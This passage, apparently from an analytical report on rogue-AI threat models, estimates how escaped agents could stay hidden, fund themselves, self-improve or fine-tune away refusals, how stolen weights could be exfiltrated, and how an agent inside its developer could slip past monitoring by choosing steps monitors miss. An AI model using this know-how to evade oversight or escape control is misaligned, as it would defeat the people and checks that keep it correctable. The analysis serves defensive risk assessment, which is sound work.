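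Staying hidden before the strike is also difficult. If 1,000 copies wait for 30 days and each has a 1% chance of discovery per day, defenders find about 260 of them before the strike. For an even chance that defenders find none, each copy's daily risk would have to be about 1 in 43,000. The remaining 740 copies could still do a great deal of harm if the discoveries did not lead defenders to them. The limits weaken the strike most if finding one copy reveals the others or the date, but this would no longer hold if the daily risk were near 1 in 43,000.

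Defenders might not respond well. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran with current and former US officials and policy analysts, who played the president's senior security advisers. The players first heard of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that the attackers were AI agents, which had spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

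The players badly wanted to know who was responsible, because the best responses to the possible attackers were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they would prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had, they would need China's help to lock down networks. Many thought existing capabilities were insufficient, and the players found that the country had little ability to shut down selected systems and no ready plan. They identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that attackers might control.

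The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread and attacked, so it provides no evidence that they could. It does suggest that slow thinking would be less of a handicap than the 42-to-1 comparison implies, because even the 21 home computers could write 900,000 tokens during a week of confusion about who was attacking.

### Secret self-improvement outside data centres

An agent that has to hide or support itself could not train a leading model from scratch. Training GPT-5 took an estimated 140 times as much computing as training Covenant-72B, which would cost at least $1 million to repeat.

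Better training methods could close that gap. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run the size of Covenant-72B's could then produce a model as good as GPT-5 after four and a half years at the slow rate, or 14 months at the fast rate. The range is wide, so this timing is uncertain. Even then, companies with far more chips would use the same methods to build something better than GPT-5, which came out in 2025. The agent would also have to learn the methods, which companies don't always publish.

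Barnett also raises the possibility that a model able to automate AI research could make rapid progress just by running, without a large training cluster. Whether this works depends on how much computing each experiment needs. Suppose an important discovery takes 1,000 test runs. If each one costs 1% as much as a $1 million training run, the total is $10 million, but if each costs 0.01% as much, the total is only $100,000. An agent living on fraud could afford the cheaper version. The cost per experiment is the number most likely to overturn the verdict on self-improvement, and there is little evidence on which figure is closer to the truth for discoveries that matter at the scale of leading models.

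The limits do little to stop an agent from fine-tuning a model to teach it a particular skill or remove its refusals, because fine-tuning is already affordable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how governments could monitor AI chips, puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the computing used in pretraining. For a model the size of GPT-5, 1% would be slightly more computing than Covenant-72B's whole training run used, so fine-tuning would cost at most a few million dollars.

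According to the same study, a model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer, without further training. This helps an agent on a server much more than one on scattered devices. Ten times as much reasoning turns a 50,000-token task into a 500,000-token one, which takes about two hours on the H100 server and nearly four days on the 21 home computers.

### Waiting for better hardware and models

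An escaped agent may only need to survive at first. Over a few years, chips will improve, models will shrink and the limits on scattered machines will loosen without any effort on its part. Running a small model on one rented RTX 3090 while it waits costs only about $1,500 a year. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting rogue AI from public information, says that an agent's ability grows with its computing power. An agent that gained resources could become more capable and use that ability to gain more.

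Survival depends heavily on how often defenders find copies. Suppose the agent has 100 copies that share nothing, and it makes no new ones. If each has a 1% chance of discovery per day, there is a 92% chance that at least one lasts a year. At 2% per day, the chance that at least one lasts falls to 6%. An agent could replace lost copies, but each new one gives defenders another opportunity to notice it.

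Uncertainty about goals also weakens the argument for waiting. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes an AI that flees its developer because it can't be sure that a successor would share its goals. An agent outside the laboratory faces the same doubt if it installs somebody else's better model, which may have different goals. It can avoid the risk by keeping its old weights, but then it benefits from faster chips and not from better models.

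The agent's opponents also improve. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because Claude wrote most of it. That overstates the gain in useful work, since more code isn't always better code, but an agent in hiding has no comparable gain. The computing budget of an agent funded by email fraud is now about 1/1,400 of Anthropic's, and would fall to about 1/22,000 after two years if the agent's income stayed the same and Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year.

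Each argument is right about different threats. If the agent benefited fully from the 13-fold yearly decline in costs, after those two years it could do 169 times as much work of a fixed difficulty for the same money. That would help with tasks that don't get harder, such as assisting in making a weapon, and with targets whose defences don't improve, such as a camera whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. Against well-equipped opponents, as in taking over a country, the agent's position gets worse while it waits.

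The balance would change if leading companies stopped improving their models while outsiders continued. A pause in AI development would give people time to make systems safer, but an agent that had already escaped could use that time to catch up. The balance would also change if defenders had better models but didn't use them to protect ordinary systems. If this takes a few months after a model's release, a hidden agent falls further behind every year, but if it takes several years, many of the agent's targets may be no better protected than when it escaped.

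### Stolen weights run by a state or company

A government or company that steals a model's weights can run them in its own data centre, with its own staff and electricity, so none of the limits on scattered machines applies. The thief doesn't have to hide the computing from a rental company or earn enough to pay for it. If the thief's home country protects the data centre, defenders can't remove the copies one at a time.

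Bandwidth matters only while the weights are being stolen. Copying a terabyte out at 100 megabits a second takes 22 hours. If the developer limits outgoing data from the machines that hold the weights to 1 megabit a second, it takes 93 days, and a 10-terabyte model takes two and a half years. Compressing the weights would shorten these times, and somebody who carries out a disk avoids the limit altogether. Still, bandwidth is the one limit that defenders can set themselves, and setting it low enough would give them months, rather than a day, to notice a theft over the network.

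Recovering stolen weights is close to hopeless. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Training normally creates many copies on different chips and many saved versions, so even an honest developer would struggle to prove it had deleted them all. If only a few people have the weights, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly confirm that nobody had made another copy.

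The thief may also lose control of the stolen model. If the model pursues goals of its own, it can do so using a data centre run by people who may understand it less well than its developer did.

### An agent inside its developer's data centre

An agent that never escapes avoids every physical disadvantage described so far, as the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did. It may also have useful access. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. An agent trying to weaken its developer's safeguards or influence how the next model is trained would have far better opportunities inside the company than on hacked devices.

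METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them very hard to shut down.

The agent faces its developer's monitoring instead of the physical limits. The developer can read what its agents write and stop them within seconds of deciding to, but it has to recognise the problem first. If 10,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, they produce 900 million tokens in the half hour that OpenAI allows for checking an alert, far too many for people to read.

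If software that monitors the agents detects each harmful step 10% of the time, it would catch a 20-step plan 88% of the time but a five-step plan only 41% of the time. If it detected half of all harmful steps, it would catch the five-step plan 97% of the time. These figures assume that detecting one step is independent of detecting the others. If an agent had learned which actions the software tends to miss, it could choose a plan made entirely of those, and adding steps would hardly raise the risk of being caught.
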